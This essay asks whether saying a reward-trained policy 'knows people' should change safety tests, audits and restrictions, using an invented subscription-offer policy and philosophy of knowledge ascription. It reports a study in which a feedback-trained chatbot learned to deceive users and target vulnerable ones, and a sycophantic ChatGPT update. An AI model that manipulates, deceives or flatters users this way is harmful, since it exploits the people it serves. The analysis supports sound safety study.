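# Whether Ascribing Knowledge of People to an AI Policy Should Change Safety Measures

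## A policy that exploits people and the question of what it knows

Some AI systems learn from how people respond to them. An advertising system learns which wording draws clicks, and a chatbot learns which answers earn a thumbs-up. Such a system can end up exploiting people, which here means getting a response out of them through a weakness such as tiredness or gullibility, even though nobody taught it any psychology. Some observers then say that the system knows how people work. Others say that it has only found what gets rewarded. The disagreement bears on AI safety because some proposed precautions depend on what a system knows about people. (What the system wants or intends is a separate matter.)

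### Learning from people's responses

The system exploits people through its policy, the trained function that maps its observations to actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, writes this as a = π(z), where z is the system's internal state, a running summary of its observations, and a is the action. Training adjusts π to raise the expected sum of a numerical reward. One of the simplest cases is the contextual bandit, which the overview illustrates with online advertising. The system sees some features of a web page, picks an ad, and collects a reward if the visitor clicks. Its choice doesn't affect which page comes next, so it can treat each decision separately.

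This set-up doesn't require an explanation of why people click. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes a Google service for such situations, where a system is "easier to experiment with than to understand". The paper defines black-box optimisation as finding the best value of a function f when one can measure f(x) for any chosen x but has no other information about f. The service suggests a setting, someone tries it and reports the score, and the service uses the scores so far to suggest the next setting. Here, black-box optimisation has a slightly wider sense and covers any training that keeps whatever scores well without using a theory of why. This includes methods that compute gradients for the policy's own parameters, since nobody has a gradient for how the customer responds.

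*Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, 2017) describes a harmless example in which the optimiser Vizier proposed recipes for chocolate chip cookies. Cooks baked the cookies, and Google employees tasted and scored them. After 144 experiments, the process had arrived at recipes with cayenne pepper in Pittsburgh and much less sugar in California. Nobody gave the optimiser a theory of taste, though chefs edited some of the early Californian recipes.

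Companies run the same kind of loop on a much larger scale. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) took pairs of old Facebook ads that differed only in their text and marked the version with more clicks per view as better. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores ad text, and then trained a language model to write text that scores highly. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those who had the new model got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those whose model only imitated curated ads. This result isn't evidence of exploitation, since an ad may draw more clicks by being clearer.

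*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on exploitation. The researchers took a chatbot that already had safety training and used other language models to simulate its users. In each round, they collected conversations and the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then updated the chatbot on those ratings. New behaviour came only from random variation in its replies. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was telling users that failed bookings had gone through and encouraging drug use in users who wanted to hear it. In one version, only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify them from cues in their background descriptions, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The users were artificial and the researchers acknowledge that some settings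 were unrealistic, but a milder case comes from a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this may have helped make the model sycophantic, or too eager to please.

The ad writer and the chatbots had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before this training began, so it isn't quite true that nobody had given them any psychology. The cookie optimiser had been given none, but it exploited no one. An invented example can describe a policy that exploits people without having been given any psychology.

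### Two policies that send the same messages

Suppose a company lets a policy choose the timing and wording of its subscription offers. The policy receives a reward of 1 for each acceptance and 0 otherwise. It tries various combinations and settles on late-night messages with a countdown, which 80% of recipients accept, compared with 20% for a plain daytime offer. The company gave it the time, some facts about each customer's account, a set of wordings and a record of who accepted, but no information about psychology.

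The arithmetic of the reward is enough to explain where training ends up. If the policy sends the late-night countdown with probability p and the plain offer otherwise, its expected reward per offer is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

This rises with p, so training pushes p towards 1. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 brings in six more acceptances per hundred offers. The formula does not include tiredness, and it would be the same if the messages worked for some other reason. A human observer will want to add that tired people deliberate less and that a countdown leaves no time to compare prices, and may be right.

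Training of this kind could produce either of two policies. A fixed-trick policy has in effect stored one rule, which is to send the countdown message late at night. A general-model policy estimates how tired or hurried each customer is, predicts how that customer would react to each available message, and sends the one most likely to work. Throughout training, that message is the late-night countdown. Both policies therefore send the same messages to the same people and get the same 80%, so records of what they sent and who accepted can't distinguish them. They may differ in transfer, meaning success at influencing people in situations unlike those of training. If customers learned to ignore countdowns, the general-model policy could use its predictions to look for another form of pressure, while the fixed-trick policy would keep sending countdowns because it has no other exploit.

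### Human models and two criteria for knowledge

The general-model policy has a human model, which the fixed-trick policy lacks. A human model is anything inside a system that represents how people think, judge or react and is used to choose outputs. It is a special case of what machine-learning researchers call a world model. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the changes depend on the agent's actions. The general-model policy fits this definition well if the customer is treated as the environment.

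Some cases are harder to classify. Vizier keeps a statistical estimate of the score that tasters would give any recipe, and the reward model of Jiang and colleagues estimates which of two ads people would click more. Both probably belong in the category because they represent how people react, although neither contains anything recognisable as hunger or boredom. The ad case is further complicated because the reward model is used during training and is not part of the policy that later writes the ads.

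Saying that a system knows something is a knowledge ascription, and the two sides of the dispute use different criteria for it. Under the behavioural criterion, a system that reliably exploits people counts as knowing about them. Someone who holds this view says that both subscription policies know that people are easier to sell to late at night, and cites the 80% as proof. We often judge people the same way. We say that a market trader whose patter works knows his customers, even if he can't explain why it works.

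On the representational criterion, a system knows about people only if an internal model of people guides its behaviour. The general-model policy knows something about people on this view, and the fixed-trick policy doesn't, whatever its acceptance rate. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a reason for looking inside the system. A program could predict every next position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, but it seems unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game.

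Li and colleagues define world models in general, not knowledge, but their definition shows what a precise version of the criterion could look like. An observation process α produces data X from a world W. The first part of a network, f₁, turns X into internal activations Z, and the rest turns Z into an output Y. The network contains a world model M if applying a simple function g to the activations gives the same result as applying a simple or humanly understandable description φ directly to the world, so that φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α. One of their examples is already a human model. A network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed, which they interpret as a model of the writer's state of mind.

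Finding such a representation inside a network isn't enough, because the network may not use it. The researchers who found the sentiment neuron therefore fixed its value by hand. The network wrote negative text when the neuron was set to zero and positive text when it was set to one, so the representation did affect the output. Researchers could test the subscription policy in the same way by finding the activations that track tiredness, setting them to "wide awake", and seeing whether the countdowns stop.

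Under another of their conditions, a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. The subscription policy receives the time of day, and people are more tired at night. Even inside the fixed-trick policy, an investigator could therefore find a signal that only tracks the time of day and mistake it for "tiredness".

The training method also doesn't settle whether a policy relies on fixed tricks or a general model of people. Li and colleagues note that model-free reinforcement learning, which has no explicit model of its environment, has produced navigation agents with what look like internal maps. So a policy that was never supplied with any psychology could be of either kind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the models that such training produces as often implicit and not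 readily accessible. A real network may well be a mixture. One trained on the board game Othello had an internal model of the board but still relied on a variety of brittle rules of thumb, which suggests treating the fixed-trick and general-model policies as two ends of a range.

The two sides agree about the general-model policy but disagree about the fixed-trick policy. In practice, they also disagree about any system that reliably exploits people and whose internal workings nobody has examined.

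### Where the question comes from

The question comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a February 2019 proposal by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute featured in its *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019). Kumar and Garrabrant urged safety researchers to work more on building advanced AI without human models. They use the term broadly, and their example is a highly accurate learned model of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. They worried, among other things, that such models make it harder for people to check a system's work independently, and that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that can predict people's mistakes needs little more to exploit them. They did not consider the question settled, and Garrabrant later debated it with the researcher Rohin Shah.

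Kumar and Garrabrant also conceded that leaving human models out may be difficult. One difficulty they listed, "implicit human models", is that even a task that seems to have nothing to do with people carries some information about the people who set it. A solver can learn something about a puzzle's designer from the puzzle. A mass transit system is for human passengers, so it is hard even to specify the task of designing one without describing them. A system can therefore pick up some psychology even when its designer leaves it out. The subscription policy is an extreme case because every reward it receives is a human decision, so no version of its task leaves people out. Whether the designer has kept human models out depends on what training has put inside the policy, but by the behavioural criterion the policy would know about people even if it had no human model inside it.

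### What depends on the answer

Someone at the company who asks why the offers go out so late may be told that the policy knows tired people say yes. This is the explanatory use of a knowledge ascription, in which people ascribe knowledge to a system to make sense of what it does or to predict what it will do next. In the engineering use, people rely on the same ascription to decide which test, audit or restriction a system gets.

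Capability evaluation tests what a system can do. An evaluator who thinks the policy knows about people may want to test it for manipulation well beyond subscription offers, while one who thinks it has found a single trick may test only countdowns. An auditor, who checks a system's outputs or conduct, has to ask whether the system's knowledge extends to auditors. The question bears most directly on a restriction on human models, since someone must decide which systems it covers. If the restriction depends on what a system knows about people, it covers the fixed-trick policy under the behavioural criterion but not under the representational one, although the customers receive the same messages at the same hour.

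A designer might be able to choose all of these measures by looking at effects on people, internal mechanisms and likely transfer, without ever using the word "knows". The dispute would then be only about words. The question is when that is true, and when ascribing knowledge of people to a policy should change the risks a designer plans for and the tests and restrictions they adopt.

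## What saying "it knows people" explains

Long before companies trained policies on clicks, philosophers and computer scientists were debating what we explain when we say that a person or machine knows something. Their examples were mostly thermostats, chess programs and burglars.

### Legitimate ascriptions and useful ones

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the AI researcher John McCarthy gave separate conditions for when ascribing a mental quality to a machine is legitimate and when it is useful. Ascribing knowledge to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it.

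Suppose a manager says that a sales assistant knows tired customers say yes. A listener learns that she can probably tell a tired customer from an alert one, that she wouldn't expect an easy yes from a night-shift worker who has just got up, and that she could do the same in another shop. Most of this also applies to the general-model policy, which estimates how tired each customer is. None of it applies to the fixed-trick policy, so by McCarthy's test it isn't legitimate to say that this policy knows tired customers say yes, even though it sends the countdowns on time.

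A more limited ascription would pass. McCarthy ascribed only three beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. The thermostat doesn't understand the concept "too cold", which belongs to the language of the person describing it. His article *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the whole room was hot and let the bed get cold. Similarly, one could say that the fixed-trick policy will think it is midnight if someone sets the server's clock wrongly. That correctly predicts countdowns at noon without referring to tiredness.

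McCarthy gave criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. The set should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as the machine receives new inputs, and explain the machine's behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. It should also be small. If two sets account equally well for a machine's outputs and internal changes, the smaller one is better, which rules out ascribing beliefs to stones. Judged only on the messages they sent in training, both subscription policies would get the same small set, with beliefs about the hour but none about tiredness. But the general-model policy also has an internal estimate that rises and falls from customer to customer, and an observer who could see it would need the richer set to account for it.

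McCarthy's condition for usefulness already covers one engineering task, repair. His reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program, even when its complete listing is available, include that its current state is usually hard to observe, that simulating it may be a billion times too slow, and that it is often easier to find a mistake by treating it as a false belief. In his example, a user of a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users, complains that his program won't run. The system's maintainer might guess that it believes the user has just had a turn, or that he has used up his quota. The maintainer can check these guesses while understanding surprisingly little of the system's inner workings.

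A maintainer who relies on a wrong ascription looks for the fault in the wrong place. Suppose a nurse on night shifts complains about getting countdowns at midnight, when she is wide awake. An engineer who decides that the policy wrongly believes she is tired will look for its estimate of her tiredness and try to correct it. The general-model policy has such an estimate, but the fixed-trick policy doesn't, so the engineer has to change its rule or retrain it. McCarthy remarked that ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure and most useful for those whose structure is largely unknown. Engineers will therefore be most tempted to base a repair on an ascription when it is hardest to check.

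### Predicting a system without looking inside

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. The physical stance is to work from the state of its parts and the laws of nature. The design stance is to work from its program, assuming that each component does its job. The intentional stance is to ascribe information and goals to the computer and work out the most rational move. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine as a rational player. Dennett added that this doesn't require the computer to really have beliefs, because the stance is a strategy that one adopts when it works.

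For the subscription policy, the intentional stance gives a quick prediction. Take its goal to be acceptances, credit it with the information that tired people accept countdowns, and expect a countdown tonight. (The goal here is just the quantity that training rewarded.)

An observer using the intentional stance predicts what a well-designed system would do, so the prediction fails where the system has a fault. One can explain a few lapses by supposing that the system lacked some piece of information. Dennett observed that as lapses accumulate, these adjustments become unwieldy, and the observer ends up dropping the assumption of rationality and predicting from the design stance. In his account, the intentional stance suits the computer's opponent, the design stance its redesigner, and the physical stance its repairman. A policy that exploits tired customers hasn't broken down in the repairman's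 sense, since every part works as training left it. Someone who wants to change it is a redesigner, and needs to find out which inputs affect the choice of message and what the reward favoured.

Dennett also argued that a successful intentional prediction can't confirm any particular picture of a system's design. We can safely predict that if a thousand American mathematicians are asked what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will answer thirty-five. But that prediction assumes only that they are competent, so we learn nothing from its success about how they multiply. Someone who credits the subscription policy with knowledge of tiredness and then predicts its messages correctly for a year has therefore found no evidence of a model of humans inside it. Dennett compared intentional talk to taking out a loan of intelligence, because the theorist still has to find a mechanism that produces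 the behavior.

Computer scientists describe a machine at several levels, from circuits through logic to programs. In *The Knowledge Level*, the AI researcher Allen Newell (1981) proposed another level above the program, where the system is an agent with goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge. The agent obeys one law, the principle of rationality. If it knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle. Newell defined knowledge entirely by what it does, and placed data structures and other representations at the level below. Unlike Dennett, he treated the existence of the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could be wrong.

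Newell's definition treats the two subscription policies alike during training, because the same goal and the same knowledge yield the same countdowns. Suppose customers then stop responding, and the policy still receives the record of who accepted. At the knowledge level, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so it should notice the change and try something else. The fixed-trick policy instead keeps using countdowns. An observer can save the principle by saying that the policy doesn't know its customers have changed, but would only think to say so after watching it fail. Newell accepted such failures and called the knowledge level radically incomplete, meaning that whole ranges of behaviour may be describable only at the level of the program.

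### Does knowledge explain persistence?

Most of these accounts would work as well with belief as with knowledge. Knowledge must also be true, but it isn't obvious that this extra requirement explains anything. A burglar who believes there is a diamond in a house will look for it whether or not he is right.

Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that knowledge explains why people persist. Logins quotes the argument at length in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* (2021). A burglar ransacks a house all night, despite the risk of discovery. Suppose he had only a true belief that the house contained a diamond, which he inferred from being told that it was under the bed, when it was in a drawer. He would look under the bed, find nothing and probably go home. If he had known that the house contained a diamond, his knowledge wouldn't have depended on that false premise,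 and he would be less likely to give up after finding nothing under the bed. He is therefore more likely to search all night if he knows about the diamond than if he has only a true belief.

Suppose that every burglar who still believes the diamond is there at midnight searches until dawn, and that the others leave. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the belief lasts until midnight in 90 out of 100 burglars who knew and in 50 out of 100 who merely believed truly. Knowledge then raises the probability of an all-night search from 0.5 to 0.9, and the whole gap comes from how often the belief survives. Magnus and Cohen (2003) used this point in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation* to argue that a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains persistence just as well as knowledge does, and can be described without mentioning knowledge. Logins replied that such a belief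 is either stubborn, which many people's knowledge is not, or has a secure hold on the truth, in which case it seems to be knowledge.

Whether or not knowledge explains why a burglar keeps searching, the argument applies only to an agent that could give up. Once the company deploys the fixed-trick policy and stops training it, nothing in the policy corresponds to a burglar finding the space under the bed empty and reconsidering. It sends countdowns with the same probability after ten refusals or ten thousand. It would do so whether its rule reflected a lasting fact about customers or one lucky week of sales. Its persistence doesn't depend on whether it knows anything, so knowledge can't explain that persistence.

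If training continues, refusals do act as contrary evidence. Suppose a policy sends whichever message has the best average record, and the plain offer stays at 20%. If the countdown's 80% comes from 20 trials, 61 refusals in a row will push its average below the plain offer's. If it comes from 20,000 trials, this takes more than 60,000 refusals. The number of trials fully explains why the policy with the longer record persists far longer, and that policy would be just as slow to change if customers had stopped responding to countdowns for good. Logins discusses a similar variant of the burglar case, due to Bernard Molyneux, in which someone removes the diamond shortly before the burglar arrives. The burglar searches all night anyway, although he can't know that the diamond is there.

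The general-model policy is more like Williamson's burglar, who knows there is a diamond somewhere in the house and so tries the drawers after finding nothing under the bed. The policy can likewise change its messages when countdowns fail, so the exploitation persists. Saying that it knows people is a fair way to convey this. But the human model and the incoming responses explain the persistence, and an engineer could describe both without deciding whether they amount to knowledge.

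### What the reward history explains

Those who think the policy has only found what gets rewarded say it sends late-night countdowns because such messages earned rewards. This is certainly true, whether or not the policy has a model of people.

The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner hoped to explain animal behaviour in much this way, without mentioning beliefs. Dennett objected that a history of rewards doesn't settle what the animal has learned. He imagined a mouse that gets food for taking exactly four steps forward and pressing a bar with its nose. Its rewards would be the same whether it had learned a sequence of bodily movements or had learned to go to the bar and press it. If the experimenter then moved the bar an inch further away, a mouse that had learned the movements would take four steps and jab its nose into empty air. Dennett thought it obvious that the mouse would take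 a fifth step.

The gap remains if we describe the rewarded effect instead of the movement. In Dennett's next example, a man gets a reward for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures. When he sees the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads distort the apparent length of lines, he will press the button under the line that looks longer, even though he was rewarded for choosing the one that was longer. Predicting his choice therefore requires some account of how things look to him now, as well as a record of his training. The subscription policy's history has the same gap, because every message that succeeded late at night was both a countdown sent at a certain hour and pressure on someone who was probably tired.

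The two explanations mostly answer different questions. The reward history explains how the policy came to send countdowns. If customers had preferred plain offers, training would have produced a policy that sent those. A knowledge ascription, understood as a claim about a human model, explains why a particular customer gets a particular message tonight. If the policy's estimate of her changed from tired to alert, the message would change, even with the same training. Both explanations can hold for the general-model policy. Dennett made the same connection for living things when he wanted theorists to explain an organism's intelligence by its design, and its design by natural selection.

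The two explanations conflict if somebody says that the policy has only found what gets rewarded. That claim denies that the policy has a human model, and the reward history can't support the denial because the same history could have produced a policy with or without one. The opposite mistake is to say that the policy sends countdowns because it has worked out how tired people think. This is false of the fixed-trick policy, whose stored rule and reward history fully explain what it does. The philosopher David Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute is to stop using the contested word and see whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "knows", the two sides could still disagree about what is inside the policy.

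### Knowledge as a design tool

In the 1980s, some engineers used knowledge ascriptions to build machines as well as to explain them. Stanley Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted two views of what it takes for a machine to know a fact. On the prevailing view, the machine had to store the fact as a sentence in a formal language or be able to derive it from stored sentences. On Rosenschein's alternative, the situated-automata approach, knowledge is a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, defined knowledge by the correlation between these states, so the machine didn't need to store any formulas. In their method, as described in a short account titled *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, the designer specifies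 the agent in a logic of knowledge, and a compiler turns the specification into a digital machine that contains no symbolic expressions and acts within a provable time limit.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses used a similar idea to analyse distributed systems, in which separate computers cooperate by exchanging messages. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, gave a definition that suits both fields. Let s be the machine's own state, and let a world state describe everything relevant, including s. Then

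a machine in state s knows p if and only if p is true in every possible world state in which the machine is in state s.

One of their examples shows how a designer can reason with this. Alice sends Bob the message "Hello" over a line that may be down. If it arrives, Bob is in a state that he could be in only if the line works, so he knows that it works. Alice is in the same state whether or not the message got through, so she doesn't know. A designer who needs her to know must add another signal, such as a reply.

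Fagin and colleagues were explicit that this kind of knowledge is external. The machine can't answer questions by consulting it, and designers use it to reason about the system from outside. It obeys a standard logic of knowledge, S5, under which a machine knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and also knows that it knows it. A thermostat, which had three beliefs on McCarthy's account, therefore knows infinitely many things on this one.

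### Facts about people that never vary

This definition gives strange results for knowledge of people. Suppose the designer allows for four kinds of world state, in which it is either late or daytime and the customer is either tired or alert. A policy whose clock shows midnight is in a state compatible with both kinds in which it is late. The policy therefore knows that the hour is late, but not that the customer is tired, because she is alert in one of the two.

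Suppose it is a general fact that tired people are more likely than alert people to accept a countdown, and that this doesn't vary with the hour or the customer. It is then true in all four world states, including the two compatible with a clock reading midnight, so the policy knows it.

Every other policy also knows that tired people are more likely to accept a countdown. For example, a policy could have no clock and only one internal state, and send everybody the plain daytime offer. That state is compatible with all four world states, and the fact about tired people is true in all of them, so the policy knows it. A thermostat also knows it in this sense. The same holds for any policy, because if p is true in every possible world state, it is true in every one compatible with s, whatever s is.

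Many of the weaknesses that make people exploitable are probably stable in this way, at least over the period a designer is modelling. A restriction on every system that knows such a fact in this sense would cover every system there is, so it wouldn't help find the dangerous ones. On McCarthy's account, the ascription is uninformative because it holds for every machine in every state. He required an ascription to distinguish a machine's present state from its other possible states or from the states of other machines.

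A designer could try to repair the definition by allowing for worlds in which people are different. Countdowns work on tired people in only some of these worlds, and the company trains a policy in each. Training leaves the policy in a state that sends countdowns where they work and plain offers where they don't. The trained policy's state now carries information about people, while the thermostat's does not. But whether the policy knows that countdowns work now depends on which worlds the designer counts as possible. Training is also noisy. If a lucky run of acceptances could produce the countdown-sending state in even one world where countdowns don't work, then under this definition a policy in that state doesn't know that they do. A graded measure such as mutual information, which quantifies how much one variable reveals about another, would handle occasional luck better.

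The definition still wouldn't distinguish between the two subscription policies. Both end up sending countdowns in the worlds where countdowns work, so the state of each carries information about whether they work. The definition also ignores what the information is used for. A spreadsheet of acceptances by hour could carry as much of it as either policy without sending anyone messages.

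## When the dispute is only about words and when it changes a decision

A thermostat knows something about tired people under Fagin and colleagues' definition, but the fixed-trick policy doesn't under the representational criterion. Two accounts of knowledge can differ this much without differing about what either machine does. A designer choosing a safety measure needs to know when such a difference matters.

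### Going round the squirrel

In 1907, the philosopher William James described people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree, and as the man walks round the trunk, it keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel in the sense that he is north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not in the sense of passing beside it and behind it, because it always faces him. James thought that once people draw this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

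David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts from this story. It defines a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in the sentence, and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. The dispute is partly verbal if it also arises from a disagreement about something other than language. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. Two people who agree on how the man and the squirrel moved are having a verbal dispute about whether he went round it. If they disagree about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute over the same sentence can be factual. Similarly, a dispute over "the policy knows people" could be verbal in one meeting and factual in the next.

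A dispute can be verbal even when one side is wrong about the language. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, discusses an example from Brendan Balcerak Jackson in which an American says that more than seven billion people live on earth. A German speaker objects that there are far fewer, because he thinks the English "billion" means the same as the German "Billion", a million million. He is mistaken about English, but the two don't disagree about the population. A linguist might likewise show that English speakers don't say "knows" unless they think there is some inner grasp of the subject. That would show which side is right about the word, but the company would learn nothing about its policy from it.

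Chalmers's method of elimination tests whether a dispute is verbal without requiring definitions, which people often can't give for the words they argue about. Suppose two parties dispute a sentence S, and the suspect term is T. They first stop using T and any words they agree are synonyms. They then look for a sentence S′ in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. The disagreement over S′ must be part of the dispute over S and must not itself be verbal. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute wasn't wholly verbal, and they can argue about S′ instead. Otherwise it was wholly verbal, apart from an exception for very basic terms.

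Roughly, the dispute over S′ is part of the dispute over S if reasonable parties who came to agree that S′ is true would also agree that S is true, and likewise if they agreed that S′ is false. S′ doesn't count if agreeing on it would settle S only by settling what T means.

Chalmers applies this to the question of whether free will is compatible with determinism. When the two sides stop saying "free will", they may find that they still disagree about whether people in a deterministic world are morally responsible for what they do, in which case their dispute is substantive. Or they may agree on exactly how much responsibility such people have, which suggests that they were arguing only about a phrase. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will usually agree about Pluto once they stop using the word "planet".

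### The dispute without the word "knows"

Suppose two engineers at the subscription company, Ben and Rita, disagree about whether its policy knows people. Ben says it does, using the behavioural criterion, and Rita says it doesn't, using the representational criterion. If they gave up only the word "knows", they could continue the same argument with "understands" or "models people", so they have to give up those terms too.

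If Ben and Rita have examined the policy and found that it is the fixed-trick one, they soon have nothing left to argue about. Both accept that late-night countdowns get an 80% acceptance rate and that nothing inside the policy tracks tiredness. For disputes about what something is, Chalmers recommends replacing the contested word with two new ones. Here, "knows₁" means knowledge by Ben's criterion and "knows₂" means knowledge by Rita's. Ben and Rita agree that the policy knows₁ about people and doesn't know₂ about them, so their dispute was wholly verbal.

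Usually, though, nobody has examined the policy, and then Ben and Rita may also disagree about facts. They may disagree about transfer, for example. Ben may expect that if the company bans countdowns, the policy will switch to another kind of pressure, such as telling customers that their friends have already subscribed. Rita may expect acceptances to drop to the 20% that a plain offer gets. Neither prediction uses a forbidden word, and a trial could show who is right. If Ben is right, the company will have to do more than block countdowns.

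They may also disagree about whether the policy has an internal state that a monitor could read, such as activations that track tiredness, not just the time, and that affect the message. If it does, the company could hold back any offer the policy sends while its estimate of tiredness is high. The fixed-trick policy has no such state, so the company would have to check its messages instead.

The company's records should show whether training drew on human responses. Both subscription policies learned from customers' acceptances, so they are alike in this respect and differ from a rule that someone in the marketing department wrote after reading a book on persuasion. That rule could send the same countdowns at the same hours, but it has no training reward to change. The company could retrain either policy to earn a reward only when a customer keeps the subscription for three months.

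The last question is whether a written rule covers the policy. The answer may depend on the words Ben and Rita have agreed to avoid.

By Chalmers's test, the original dispute need not include any of these questions. If Ben holds strictly to the behavioural criterion, he will still say that the policy knows people after it fails in every new situation, because it still exploits them in the old one. He and Rita would then have a verbal dispute about knowledge and a separate factual dispute about transfer. Many people who say that a system knows people are less strict and would withdraw the claim if the system failed in new situations, so their dispute with Rita is at least partly about transfer. Rita can find out which kind of dispute she is in by asking the other person what result would change his mind.

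### Rules and contracts

Chalmers thinks that the meanings of words sometimes matter. To decide whether someone has broken a law, people often have to settle what its words mean, and what counts as "marriage" or "murder" can seriously affect someone's life. The same is true of contracts. In a Monty Python sketch, a man who has paid for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. The two characters can't ignore the meaning of "argument", because it determines whether he has received what he paid for.

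Suppose the company's safety standard requires an extra review for "any system that knows how customers think". Ben and Rita can agree on every fact about the fixed-trick policy and still have to decide whether it gets the review. Replacing "knows" with two words, one for each meaning, doesn't help, since the standard uses only "knows". They have to ask how the company defined the word, how it has applied the standard before, and what the review was for.

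People who can amend the standard can avoid the problem by writing down what they care about. If they care about harm to tired customers, the standard could require a review whenever a system gets many more acceptances from tired customers than from alert ones. If they worry about new exploits, it could require a trial in which the company blocks the old one. But the company must follow a law as written, and laws differ in whether they mention effects on people or inferences about people's states.

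### Whether anything is left over

Rita may feel that the method has left out what she was arguing about. She and Ben now agree that the policy exploits people and has no human model, but they still disagree about whether exploiting people is really knowledge.

Chalmers considers this reply and doubts that the remaining disagreement matters. The parties may disagree about how a community uses the word, or about which concept people ordinarily have in mind, and linguists and psychologists can investigate both. He grants that someone could make the answer matter, for example by offering a prize for it, but the judges could then award the prize just by settling how people use the word. A dispute about the exact location of one particle is normally pointless too. But if the course of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on that particle, nobody could settle the dispute by studying how people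 use words.

Ben and Rita's remaining disagreement about whether the policy knows about people should not change which safety measure they choose, as long as they give harm to customers the same weight. Blocking a message, monitoring an internal state and changing the reward all act on what the policy sends, computes or learns from. Ben and Rita agree on these facts, so they should predict the same costs and the same harm under each measure.

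Rita and Ben could choose differently if one of them thought knowledge mattered in its own right. Rita might say it is worse to be exploited by something that knows you than by a rule that happens to catch you at midnight. Many people feel this way about human con artists. But when she explains why, she will probably mention that the system picks out each person's weak moments, or that it could exploit the same person in other ways. She and Ben have already taken account of those facts without using the word "knowledge". If she can't name any such fact, she is asking the company to treat two policies differently even though customers lose the same amount to each and face the same future risks from each.

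She could also appeal to the exception for basic terms. Chalmers accepts that some disputes are real even though no other words can express them. He calls these bedrock disputes and suggests that "ought" and "conscious" may give rise to them, noting that some philosophers may add "know". Cohnitz objects that this exempts philosophical disputes too easily. Cohnitz uses an example from Chalmers in which humans see two objects on a table with two apples, while Martians see three because they also count the pair. Chalmers suggests that they could settle the matter by saying there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". Cohnitz replies that each side may have its own basic concept of existence and keep insisting that its count is the true one. The two sides would still be talking past each other, but new terms wouldn't end the argument.

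The company doesn't need to decide between Chalmers and Cohnitz. If "know" is a basic term, then Ben and Rita have a real disagreement that they can't state in other terms. But their disagreement still doesn't change the messages, the customers' losses or the effect of any measure.

### What a test is worth

Even a factual question may not be worth answering. Decision analysts measure this by the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, an article in the journal *Decision Analysis*, gives the usual definition for a risk-neutral person as the expected monetary benefit of learning the answer to an uncertain question before choosing. A lecture from the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, explains perfect information by imagining an expert whose forecasts are always correct. In its example, an investor already plans to buy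 high-risk stock because it has the highest expected return. A forecast that the market will rise doesn't change that decision. For a risk-neutral person, information has value only if some possible answer would change the choice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company assigns a probability of 0.3 to having the general-model policy and 0.7 to having the fixed-trick one. It can block countdowns at a cost of 1, or it can impose a broad restriction, under which staff set the timing and the policy chooses only among plain wordings. The broad restriction costs 4 in lost sales and stops both policies from exploiting anyone. If the company only blocks countdowns and has the general-model policy, that policy finds other ways to exploit customers and causes a further loss of 20.

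| Choice | Cost if fixed-trick (0.7) | Cost if general-model (0.3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block countdowns | 1 | 21 | 7 |
| Broad restriction | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Perfect test, then the cheaper measure | 1 | 4 | 1.9 |

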